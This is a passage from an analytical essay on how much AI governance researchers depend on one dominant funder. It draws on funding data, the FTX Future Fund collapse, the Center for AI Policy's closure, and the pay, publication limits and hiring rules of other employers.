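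Muehlhauser said this was untrue, and specifically untrue of his own team. As a counterexample he pointed to a large project that several donors were funding together. The commenter estimated that donors other than Good Ventures were contributing about $20 million a year to it, and gave Open Philanthropy credit for half of that. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year, so Open Philanthropy would need roughly three such projects to bring the foundation's share down to 95%:

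600 / (600 + 3 × 10) ≈ 95%

The commenter offered to bet that the share was above 90% for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but accepted that it could be much lower for AI governance. So the two disagreed mainly about the organization's other work.

Figures published later suggest that 95% was too high even for the whole organization. In 2025, Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than 50% and more than doubled the part from donors other than Good Ventures. Working backward from the 2025 totals gives roughly $100 million from those donors in 2024, out of about $670 million, so Good Ventures' share was about 85%. If Open Philanthropy gets credit for only half of the outside money, as the commenter proposed, that share rises to about 92%. The remaining disagreement is about how much the other donors would have given without advice, which is very hard to measure.

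The share of grants also understates the organization's reliance on its founding donors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna and Moskovitz covered its operating costs as well as most of its grants, so they also paid for the staff who advised other donors. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organization has given away since it began.

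### How many people work in the field?

A public count from September 2025 lists 45 organizations that do non-technical AI safety work, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff between them. Most of this work is governance, policy or advocacy. The compiler found the organizations with the help of an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety.

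That last step involved a lot of guesswork. The count includes 20 FTEs for CSET, which has had more than 50 full-time staff, because only some of them work on AI safety. It includes 25 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but one of the centre's researchers thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Other readers thought the count was too low overall because it omits people who work on AI safety at organizations that do not use the label. RAND and CNAS are missing. More than 300 researchers on Google Scholar now list AI governance as an interest, up from 45 in 2022, so the field has grown, but the listings do not show how many of them work on it full-time.

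In 2025, the head of a small US advocacy group separately counted 202.5 FTEs in AI governance research and 55.75 in advocacy in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The method was to read staff biographies on organizations' websites and LinkedIn, classify people by job title, and divide managers and support staff between research and advocacy in proportion to their organization's work. The count leaves out government employees, technical researchers, people who recruit or train others, and professors without a post at a relevant institute. It also excludes Epoch AI's 22 staff, because they mainly study trends in AI.

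The person who made this count was arguing for more spending on advocacy, and most of the field's institutional donors had declined to fund the group. The list of names and employers is not public. But these problems do not affect the main result much. The count excluded the group's own ten staff, and if all of them were advocates, the ratio would still be about three to one.

Because the field is so small, individual grantmakers matter a great deal. According to a recruitment notice titled *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new member of Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, enough to fund "dozens or hundreds of people" full-time. Even dozens would be a noticeable fraction of either headcount. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its approval process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person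 besides its main investigator.

In the September 2025 count, the largest employers are the European Union's AI Office, with 50 of the 489 FTEs, and GovAI, with 40. The concentration index by employer is about 400, well below the 1,800 line and less than an eighth of the 2026 figure for funders. But this calculation treats employers that share a funder as independent of one another.

### Which employers depend on Coefficient Giving?

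Public records usually give the size of a grant but not the grantee's whole budget, so it is easier to show that an employer receives a lot from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) than to calculate what share of its budget that money makes up. CSET is the clearest case in governance, since it has named Open Philanthropy as its main funder.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years, or about $23 million a year. Coefficient Giving described this as more than double its support over the previous four years, so that support averaged less than $8.5 million a year. Epoch is using the money to roughly triple its capacity, and many of the new jobs will probably depend on what happens when the grant ends.

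Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists two grants to GovAI totaling $2,995,207, which followed an earlier award in November 2024. The two grants come to about $75,000 for each of GovAI's roughly 40 FTEs. That is a large contribution, but probably not enough on its own to run the institute for a year. The grants' share of GovAI's budget is uncertain because the total budget is not available here.

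BlueDot Impact's chief executive said in September 2026 that the organization had raised $71 million in total. Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million grant in 2025 is 36% of that, and its full share is higher because it has since given BlueDot more money to run a career grants program.

FAR.AI is a research nonprofit that does mainly technical work, but it shows how a list of donors can mislead. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), a single three-year grant from Coefficient Giving was worth $28.7 million, so the other four seem to have given little. One of them, CSET, got most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

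Some employers try to avoid this degree of dependence. Coefficient Giving said that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a grantee sets that limit near half, each dollar it raises from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has occasionally encouraged this with formal matching grants. If Good Ventures withdraws, an employer with such a limit will not lose all its funding at once, but it may still have to cut many jobs.

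### If governments and companies count

The September 2025 headcount is broader than the group of people whose jobs depend on philanthropy. It includes 85 FTEs at the EU's AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Another 20 work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 15 work at Open Philanthropy itself. Without these, 369 FTEs remain, about three-quarters of the total.

Mainstream foundations account for some of the rest. The Nuffield Foundation established the Ada Lovelace Institute in London (15 FTEs in the count), and the Leverhulme Trust paid to set up the Leverhulme Centre (25 FTEs). Leaving out both organizations reduces the number to 329.

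Coefficient Giving's decisions are most likely to matter for these jobs, although it does not fund all of them. If it paid for 72% of them, the same as its share of AI safety grants in 2025, it would be paying for about 240 of the original 489, or just under half. The real proportion could be well below that, because the count includes no policy staff at Anthropic or Meta and very few government officials outside the specialized AI institutes. Some of the remaining nonprofits may also receive nothing from Coefficient Giving.

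The other employers are relevant only if a researcher would accept jobs with them. Someone willing to work on AI policy in a ministry, a company or a traditional foundation's institute has several large sources of funding to choose from. For someone who wants to study catastrophic risk at an independent nonprofit, the concentration of grants is the better measure, and more than half of that money still comes through one organization.

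## Do other funders step in when the largest one says no?

A second funder makes a researcher less dependent on the first only if it will pay for the same work, has enough money and can decide before the salary runs out. Other funders had three chances to step in between 2022 and 2025, when one large funder collapsed, another stopped funding several areas, and a policy group in Washington ran out of donors. Well-connected organizations replaced the lost money fairly easily. Others replaced part of it after months of waiting, and the policy group closed.

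### The FTX Future Fund, 2022

For most of 2022 the field had a second large funder, the Future Fund. It opened that February to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Its main source of money was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

By June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, including both technical research and governance, and totaled $20 million. One grant that clearly supported governance gave the Federation of American Scientists $1 million, enough to pay a researcher and an assistant for three years to work on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers.

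The fund also offered applicants a different kind of decision-maker by giving more than 100 "regrantors" their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours, and they made 60 of the 76 AI grants. The fund's staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors found, so regranting added to the field and did more than duplicate Open Philanthropy's judgment.

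FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The staff of its Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund had announced grants of more than $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at top universities. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that some researchers at leading universities never received the money they were promised, while others were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. A Cambridge student dropped out after a grant fell through.

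Grantees with money due in installments were especially at risk. Fortune (2022) reported that another of Bankman-Fried's charities had promised $5 million to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. ProPublica had received the first payment, but the charity put the 2023 and 2024 payments on hold. An employer that relies on a three-year grant to hire staff takes the same risk.

A bad year for technology wealth hit both of the field's large funders. As FTX failed, Open Philanthropy, the obvious replacement, announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it was pausing most new grants for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. It promised to honor its existing commitments, prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees and keep considering urgent requests. Longterm Wiki attributes the pause to FTX's collapse and the falling price of shares in Meta, the source of much of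 Moskovitz's fortune.

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked in its own focus areas, including AI risk. It said it would judge them by its usual standard and did not guarantee funding. It eventually recommended $753,162 to support career changes by individual grantees. That was more than a third of the total value of the Future Fund's smallest awards, the 119 grants of less than $50,000 it had made by June 2022, which were worth about $2 million. The same sum would have covered only a few six-figure grants to academics.

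The organizations' experiences varied a great deal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small technical group, had received $1.25 million from FTX. ARC said in *Funding from FTX* that it would set the money aside because it had spent little of it and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It later returned the grant, less expenses, to the bankruptcy estate.

The Legal Priorities Project, a group of legal scholars that was shifting its research toward AI risk, had a harder time. It spent about $1.1 million in 2022 and needed at least that much to maintain its work through 2023, with a core team of 6.7 FTEs. In June 2023, seven months after the collapse, Open Philanthropy recommended a $170,000 grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project*, enough for less than two months at the 2022 rate of spending. The group survived with help from elsewhere and is now the Institute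 for Law & AI.

Some researchers kept their jobs but changed their plans. A Rethink Priorities team looking for very large projects to launch reported that such projects now seemed less relevant and that the crash might have made new research questions important. This is a rare published example of a funding change altering a research agenda without anyone refusing a proposal.

The collapse also affected other funders that researchers might have turned to. The Future Fund's largest published grants included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for Longview's own grantmaking, so this smaller funder had been relying on one of the field's biggest.

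### Good Ventures leaves some areas, 2024

Moskovitz later wrote that when FTX arrived, it felt like the start of a field with many funders, and that after FTX was gone he became fixated again on the problem of having so few. In 2024, Good Ventures decided to do less itself.

Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and stop adding new causes for the time being. The sub-causes made up less than 10% of any one focus area and less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, or less than about $30 million of the roughly $600 million it gives each year. Good Ventures said that its leaders were stretched too thin, that the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision. It hoped other donors would take over funding some of the work.

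Those donors had little information at first. Open Philanthropy's announcement gave only one example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, and neither organization published a full list. People who followed the field worked out others, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Several donors asked for the list because they could not easily fill gaps they didn't know about.

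Rethink Priorities was among the organizations that lost money. Good Ventures' support for research on invertebrates and wild animals had paid for much of the organization's work over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, agreed fairly quickly to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026. Several months after the announcement, Rethink Priorities' other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It had raised some money for research on digital minds, but without long-term commitments.

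Most of this lies outside AI governance, but Good Ventures had also become reluctant to fund right-of-center work on AI policy and some research on the long-term future. People disagree about how far that reluctance went. Open Philanthropy had earlier supported a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union, so it had no general rule against conservative grantees. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would again consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case, and was open to funding research on digital minds. Good Ventures may therefore turn out to be a more important source of money for these grantees than any new funder.

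Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation than the official statement. He said that every grant used up attention, energy and political influence as well as money, and that critics held him responsible for whatever his money supported, even when someone else had chosen the grantee. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, but his staff persuaded him that the public would still blame him for its choices. If they were right, a dominant donor cannot easily create an independent funder with its own money.

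The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Open Philanthropy was largely to blame for the lack of other funders. Open Philanthropy had declined to support his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which were both meant to help more donors give money away, and had discouraged him from doing it. Another researcher replied that paying for such programs would have been closer to regranting than to real diversification, since Tallinn was already willing to give. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded people from seeking other donors, and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

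Some people in the debate over the withdrawal also claimed that grantees learned from it to avoid controversy. That claim is more about the consequences of disagreement than about whether other funders replaced the money.

### The Center for AI Policy, 2023–2025

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted the US Congress to pass strong laws against catastrophic AI risks. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can endorse candidates and can lobby more freely than an ordinary charity. Gifts to it were not tax-deductible.

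Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, described the group's goals and work in a spring 2025 funding appeal. CAIP had drafted a model law requiring private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found them inadequate. The draft also covered legal liability, the monitoring of AI chips and emergency powers. CAIP published it in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on agency regulation.

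In just under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff, organized 20 events, published 14 research papers and appeared in 46 news stories. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, though none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe could not name the offices without breaking Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders could not check how important the edits were. The meetings are easier to verify, but their number doesn't show whether any of them changed a vote. CAIP was therefore hard to evaluate, as any lobbying group would be.

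CAIP had also changed rapidly. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and much of that group left soon after the first professional hires arrived the following winter. CAIP had no fundraiser until October 2024 and reached its full size of ten staff only in January 2025, a few months before it ran short of money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP more than once. Other funders turned it down:

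- The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024 and said it had too many applications to give feedback. One of its managers later said that CAIP seemed to be blurring the risk of human extinction together with more ordinary problems, such as unreliable AI, and might give up candor for influence.
- Open Philanthropy respected CAIP's policy ideas, but did not think its likely impact met the "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It doubted CAIP's political skills, and found its lobbying record better than it had first thought but still not compelling.
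- Longview said that CAIP was doing good work, but that its donors already had more promising opportunities in AI policy than they could fund.
- Macroscopic Ventures consulted advisers and declined without giving a reason.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not make up the difference. One of its evaluators had found more excellent US policy groups than there was money to fund. Another, who was not a Washington insider, had mostly deferred to insiders. In an appeal, Green-Lowe said CAIP had 30 days to find money. It did not find enough, and by June 2025 it had stopped operating because it could no longer pay its staff.

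### Poor management or a bias against advocacy?

A former CAIP staff member who wrote about the closure gave weight to both explanations. CAIP had hired too quickly, which put people in unsuitable jobs and left it short of technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The writer first suspected that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but several people who knew the funders attributed the refusals mainly to CAIP's own shortcomings, and the writer came to think these had mattered more than they first seemed to. The account deserves some weight because the writer had worked at CAIP and wanted funders to spend more on lobbying.

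CAIP's director blamed the funders' preferences more. The director thought grantmaking teams were made up mostly of people with research backgrounds, who found research easier to appreciate than lobbying, and that the teams had no written scoring criteria that might have corrected this bias. The former staff member's best guess was that direct advocacy got less than 3% of AI safety funding, though the plausible range was 1% to 15%, partly because many funders do not publish their political grants.

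There are other reasons for a low share. Many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot easily give to a 501(c)(4), and individual donors lose a tax deduction, so the same philanthropic budget buys less lobbying than research. Funders also fear that lobbying will turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, the "sign uncertainty" that Open Philanthropy described in 2020. Clumsy lobbying may do more harm than a weak research paper, which mostly wastes money, because it can make later lobbying harder.

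The funders' other grants suggest that they did not reject advocacy altogether. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI in Washington, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported several such groups. If the funders had simply disliked lobbying, these groups should have failed too. More likely, they held lobbyists to a higher standard than researchers, and CAIP did not meet it. CAIP's failure does not show whether that standard was too high.

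The fund that distributes Tallinn's money was CAIP's most important institutional supporter, even though Tallinn had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. This fits poorly with the suspicion of some observers that donors had a conflict of interest because several of them had invested in AI companies that strict laws would constrain.

### When several refusals amount to one

Being turned down by four or five funders is stronger evidence that a group is weak if those funders decided independently.

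Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak. Each funder rejects 90% of the weak ones and, because money is short, 50% of the strong ones. If four funders decide independently, they will all reject a weak applicant 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time and a strong one 0.5⁴ = 6% of the time. The chance that an applicant with four refusals is weak is therefore:

0.66 / (0.66 + 0.06) ≈ 91%

If the other three funders copy the first, four refusals contain no more information than one, and the chance that the applicant is weak is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%. A strong applicant's risk of being refused by all four rises from 6% to 50%. Real funders fall somewhere between deciding independently and copying outright.

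Several things could make their decisions similar. The first is that grantmakers come from the same small community and may share its blind spots. Some work for more than one funder. The researcher who wrote the Rethink Priorities review, for example, had also been a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and a regrantor for the Future Fund. In CAIP's case, a Long-Term Future Fund manager had worked there until February 2024 and left with doubts about its results. His opinion was better informed than most, but other funders could also give it more weight than one person's opinion should have.

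Funders also ask for advice, often from the same people. If the evaluator who deferred to Washington insiders consulted the same ones as Open Philanthropy, both decisions rested partly on the same opinions. This can be sensible, since a small funder with a few part-time staff would waste a lot of effort if it ignored what a larger one had already learned.

Finally, a funder may reasonably suspect a problem with a group that is still looking for money after Open Philanthropy has investigated it. If the funder declines for that reason, the next one sees two refusals, although only one funder has investigated. Economists call this an information cascade. None of the letters CAIP received cited another funder's decision, so there is no direct evidence of a cascade in its case. Good Ventures tried to prevent one in 2024 by stating publicly that its exit was not a judgment on the grantees' work.

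Funders can also reach the same decision independently, because those who investigate the same organization will find the same staff turnover and thin legislative record. The stated reasons for rejecting CAIP differed, from its political skills to the clarity of its message, as one would expect if the assessments were partly separate. But Open Philanthropy, Longview and an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund all mentioned a shortage of money for US policy groups. CAIP may have deserved support and still ranked below the last group that each of them could afford.

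### Organizations and individual researchers

Researchers can continue their careers after their organization fails. A funder that rejects a policy group may still be willing to fund some of the group's staff at another institute. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers was a former CAIP employee. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI law, moved from the Legal Priorities Project to GovAI in 2022.

Researchers with personal grants have less of a buffer than institutes, which can draw on reserves or delay hiring when a payment fails to arrive. A student who depends on a single grant may have to leave within weeks, as the one in Cambridge did. But an individual's grant is much easier to replace. The Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants averaged about $43,000, which could support one person for several months. CAIP had cost roughly $2 million over two years, so another year would have taken more than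 20 grants of that size, or the Transformative AI Fund's entire starting budget.

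## Where else can an AI governance researcher work?

AI companies and governments can pay a researcher without funding from Coefficient Giving, but companies restrict what their staff publish, and politicians can abruptly change what a government body does. Universities and think tanks allow more freedom, although Coefficient Giving also funds some of their work on AI. Which of these jobs a researcher can get depends heavily on citizenship, training and seniority.

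### AI companies

Companies probably pay the most. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Policy staff may earn less than engineers, and there were only 20 of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the September 2025 headcount.

In return, the company gets a say in what its researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, said the reviews affected which projects people were willing to start.

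Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he accepted that a company may reasonably limit publication and said he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. He also thought that working closely with colleagues every day had probably biased his analysis, and that people were right to question policy ideas from anyone with a financial interest. He planned to start or join a nonprofit, which would make him independent of OpenAI but move him into the part of the field where Coefficient Giving directs most of the grants.

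Economists at OpenAI have had similar complaints. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist, was one of at least two employees who reportedly quit because the company had become more guarded about negative findings, such as the number of jobs AI might replace. He moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). OpenAI replied that its economic research covers possible disruption as well as benefits (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*).

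Anonymous sources later told The New York Times that Chris Lehane, whom OpenAI hired in 2024, had stopped or sidelined several research projects. According to Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, their subjects included AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use and long-run economic forecasts. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the projects were politically awkward or weak.

Limits on what employees can say vary between companies. In an online discussion in 2025, a Google DeepMind researcher guessed that an employee who used media interviews to call the whole industry reckless would lose permission to give more, and might be fired for doing it repeatedly against instructions. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that a global moratorium on AI progress for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement on the present situation, and that expressing such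 views inside Anthropic had not caused much trouble. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that a researcher should ask about a company's rules before assuming they are strict.

### Government bodies

Three government bodies employ researchers to study the most advanced AI systems. The US body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

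| Body | Size | Pay for researchers | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £85,000 to £135,000 | Open in September 2026 |
| CAISSI | Annual budget of about $10 million | About $195,000 (an outside estimate of what it needs to offer) | None at the end of September 2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit | $55,000 to $120,000 in older advertisements, with little tax | About 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows |

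The UK's AI Security Institute is the strongest alternative for someone who can work in London. It has £66 million a year and what it describes as long-term funding commitments, publishes much of its research, and gives grants to outside teams. Its salary range is from its job advertisement, *Research Scientist, AISI*. People do move there from the field. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI.

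Most of the AI Security Institute's work is technical, however, so a policy researcher who can't design experiments will find fewer openings there. One team's work is close to governance research. The institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* advertisement describes a group that uses technical evidence about where AI is heading to help the government prepare. The staff are civil servants, and the civil service's code of conduct limits how openly they can criticize government policy.

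CAISSI is a far weaker alternative. None of its six teams was hiring when NIST, which houses it, last updated *Careers at CAISSI* on September 30, 2026. CAISSI requires US citizenship and in-person work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people, even if none of it is spent on computing. The plan in NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) would raise the budget to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, enough for about 80 people.

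CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he was removed after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. If the Post is right, a job at one AI company can close off a later job in government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

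The center has also stopped publishing its research. After reports in June that officials had ordered this, Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. Budd is a Republican senator, so the concern extended beyond the president's opponents. By November the center still was not publishing, and former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Either way, moving from a nonprofit to CAISI would not have let a researcher publish more freely.

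The EU AI Office is growing because it enforces the EU's AI Act. Its two enforcement units employ a total of 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so adding 40 would increase their staff by more than half. The overall staff numbers come from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes the salaries as decent by academic standards but far below what companies pay.

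The new posts suit governance researchers better than most government jobs. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from forecasters, social scientists and specialists in loss of control, as well as engineers and lawyers. But applicants need EU citizenship and a second EU language, and must pass a selection test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a maximum of six years in total. The Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment if it doesn't get the budget.

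EU staff in Brussels have some protection when they want to publish. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, an employee must give notice before publishing anything about the Union's work, and the employer can object only if it can show that this would seriously harm the Union's interests. Unlike an AI company's legal department, the employer has a deadline, and if it does not reply within 30 working days, the employee may publish.

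### Universities and think tanks

Universities offer the most intellectual freedom, and a tenured professor can offend any funder without losing their salary. But few governance researchers have tenure. Many of those at universities work in centers that depend on grants, such as Georgetown's CSET, so changing employers may not change who funds their work. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including nonprofits, universities and individual academics. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

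Researchers at a university center also depend on the university, which can close the center even if it has a willing donor. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, but by the institute's own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from fundraising and hiring in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024.

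Moving to a general think tank may not mean changing funders, since RAND and CNAS have also taken Open Philanthropy's money for AI governance work. It helps a job applicant to know who funds the particular program and for how long. When a grant ends, an institution as large as RAND may be able to keep an analyst employed by moving them to a government contract or another subject, which a small AI institute cannot do.

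### Traditional foundations, advocacy and other professions

Foundations with no connection to effective altruism fund some AI research, and two of them set up the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Leverhulme Centre. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, more than any AI safety funder except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Its priorities include democracy, education, culture and work. Someone who studies liability or labor could therefore apply with little adjustment, but a specialist in preventing AI systems from escaping human control would probably have to change subject.

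Advocacy is a more natural move for researchers tired of writing reports. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes several groups as growing but warns that the job market is still small and that full-time work may be hard to find without relevant skills. Experience at an AI company, a think tank or a university makes a candidate more credible. The guide also says that moving from government into advocacy is usually easier than the reverse, so a researcher who wants to try both should probably start with government. Advocacy may be the least financially secure of these choices, as the staff of the Center for AI Policy found.

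Finally, a researcher can leave the field. Lawyers can return to practice, economists can join a bank or a ministry, and programmers can write software. These jobs end the dependence on Coefficient Giving, but the researcher then has to give up governance research or do it unpaid.

### What ties researchers to the field

The strongest reason researchers stay in AI governance is probably that they want to work on this problem rather than another. This also makes dependence hard to measure, because an outsider can't easily tell whether someone stays from conviction or for lack of alternatives.

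Specialized knowledge also makes it harder for researchers to leave the field, although demand for some of it is growing. A few years ago almost nobody outside the field would have paid for expertise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but governments now advertise jobs that call for it.

A good reputation in the field may count for little elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a small team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was far easier than vetting a stranger. A researcher with many friends in the field benefits from this habit, but loses that advantage on leaving. Many researchers also share offices, houses and social circles with grantmakers and with one another, so a quarrel at work can harm their social lives too.

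Publication records make the move to a university particularly hard. Much of the field's work appears as reports, preprints and forum posts, partly because researchers who expect rapid progress in AI don't want to wait for peer review. The head of one safety nonprofit told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. A policy team may value a timely 20-page report, but a committee hiring an assistant professor will mostly look for journal articles. Someone who has spent five productive years at an institute may therefore look less qualified on paper than a new PhD. Some academics also distrust the community. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared this attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion, though she added that AI safety has since become very popular.

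For foreign researchers, immigration rules can matter more than any of this. A worker in the United States on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled specialists, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. That may be too little time for a funder to review a new grant. Universities and many nonprofit research organizations can sponsor these visas outside the annual quota, but most companies cannot, so a move from a university to an AI company may depend on a lottery.

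### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman studied the link between leaving and speaking up in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Leaving and complaining can support each other. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could go elsewhere, and that person has less to fear from complaining. In the simple model of outside options, a researcher with a better alternative also gives up less to please a funder.

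But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed inefficient even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service were the most likely to complain, but they switched to trucks. The same could happen in AI governance if the most independent researchers keep leaving for companies and governments. Those who remained at grant-funded institutes would have fewer alternatives, and they might complain less for that reason alone.

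A forum author who writes as RobertM described how having a fallback affects candor. After moving to Berkeley in 2022 to work on LessWrong, he was surprised by how often he heard that people were withholding criticism, many for fear of annoying an important funder. In early 2023 he argued that they overestimated both how likely they were to lose funding and how much losing it would hurt them. He also argued that they should speak up even if the fear was justified, because their silence left everyone else with a false picture.

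He then considered why the advice was easy for him to give. He had been a software engineer for years before he joined the field. If he somehow offended everyone who hired or gave grants in the areas he cared about, he would have to abandon that work, which would hurt a great deal. But he expected to find another engineering job, was under no pressure to find it quickly, and had friends and family in Los Angeles who would be glad to have him back. He acknowledged that many others did not have these fallbacks.

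RobertM was not a governance researcher, and no funder had punished him, so he was describing what he expected to happen. One reader who had also dismissed these fears replied that an organization devoted to the long-term future had politely rejected their job application because, it said, they did not accept the philosophy behind its work. An employer can reasonably want staff who share its aims, but the reader concluded that publishing doubts could hurt people more than RobertM supposed, especially those who relied on the movement for an income.

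Hirschman also noticed that some things are impossible to leave. Parents who move their children to a private school still live in a town that the public schools help to shape. Similarly, researchers who expect an AI catastrophe will be in as much danger after they resign as before, so they may prefer to stay and argue. They may also stay but say less than they think, to keep their influence. Hirschman was scathing about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but put off resigning in the hope of preventing something worse. The Google DeepMind researcher defended a milder version of this choice, arguing that work inside the company did more good than outspoken interviews would.

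### Who is most exposed?

Early-career researchers are probably in the weakest position. They often have short contracts, little savings and no track record that employers outside the field would recognize. They are also easy to replace. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a training program for new AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The AI Office requires at least two years of relevant experience for its lawyer posts, so someone who goes straight from a law degree into a governance fellowship may not qualify.

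A 24-year-old researcher can still take a doctorate or retrain without giving up much. A 35-year-old who has only worked in AI governance, has a family and needs a visa may be more vulnerable to a loss of funding, even with a better salary.

Senior researchers usually have more choices, as Brundage and Leung show, because companies and governments already know their work. But an institute director who could find another job within a month may still keep quiet in front of a funder, because the institute's other staff could not find jobs as quickly.

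A second profession gives the best protection, provided the researcher can still practice it. Programmers, lawyers, economists and doctors can earn a living without the approval of anyone in AI governance. This advantage fades with time away from practice. RobertM had been in his new job for only about six months when he wrote, and an engineer who has spent ten years on AI policy might find it much harder to return to the old career.

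## What does it cost a researcher to disagree with the funder?

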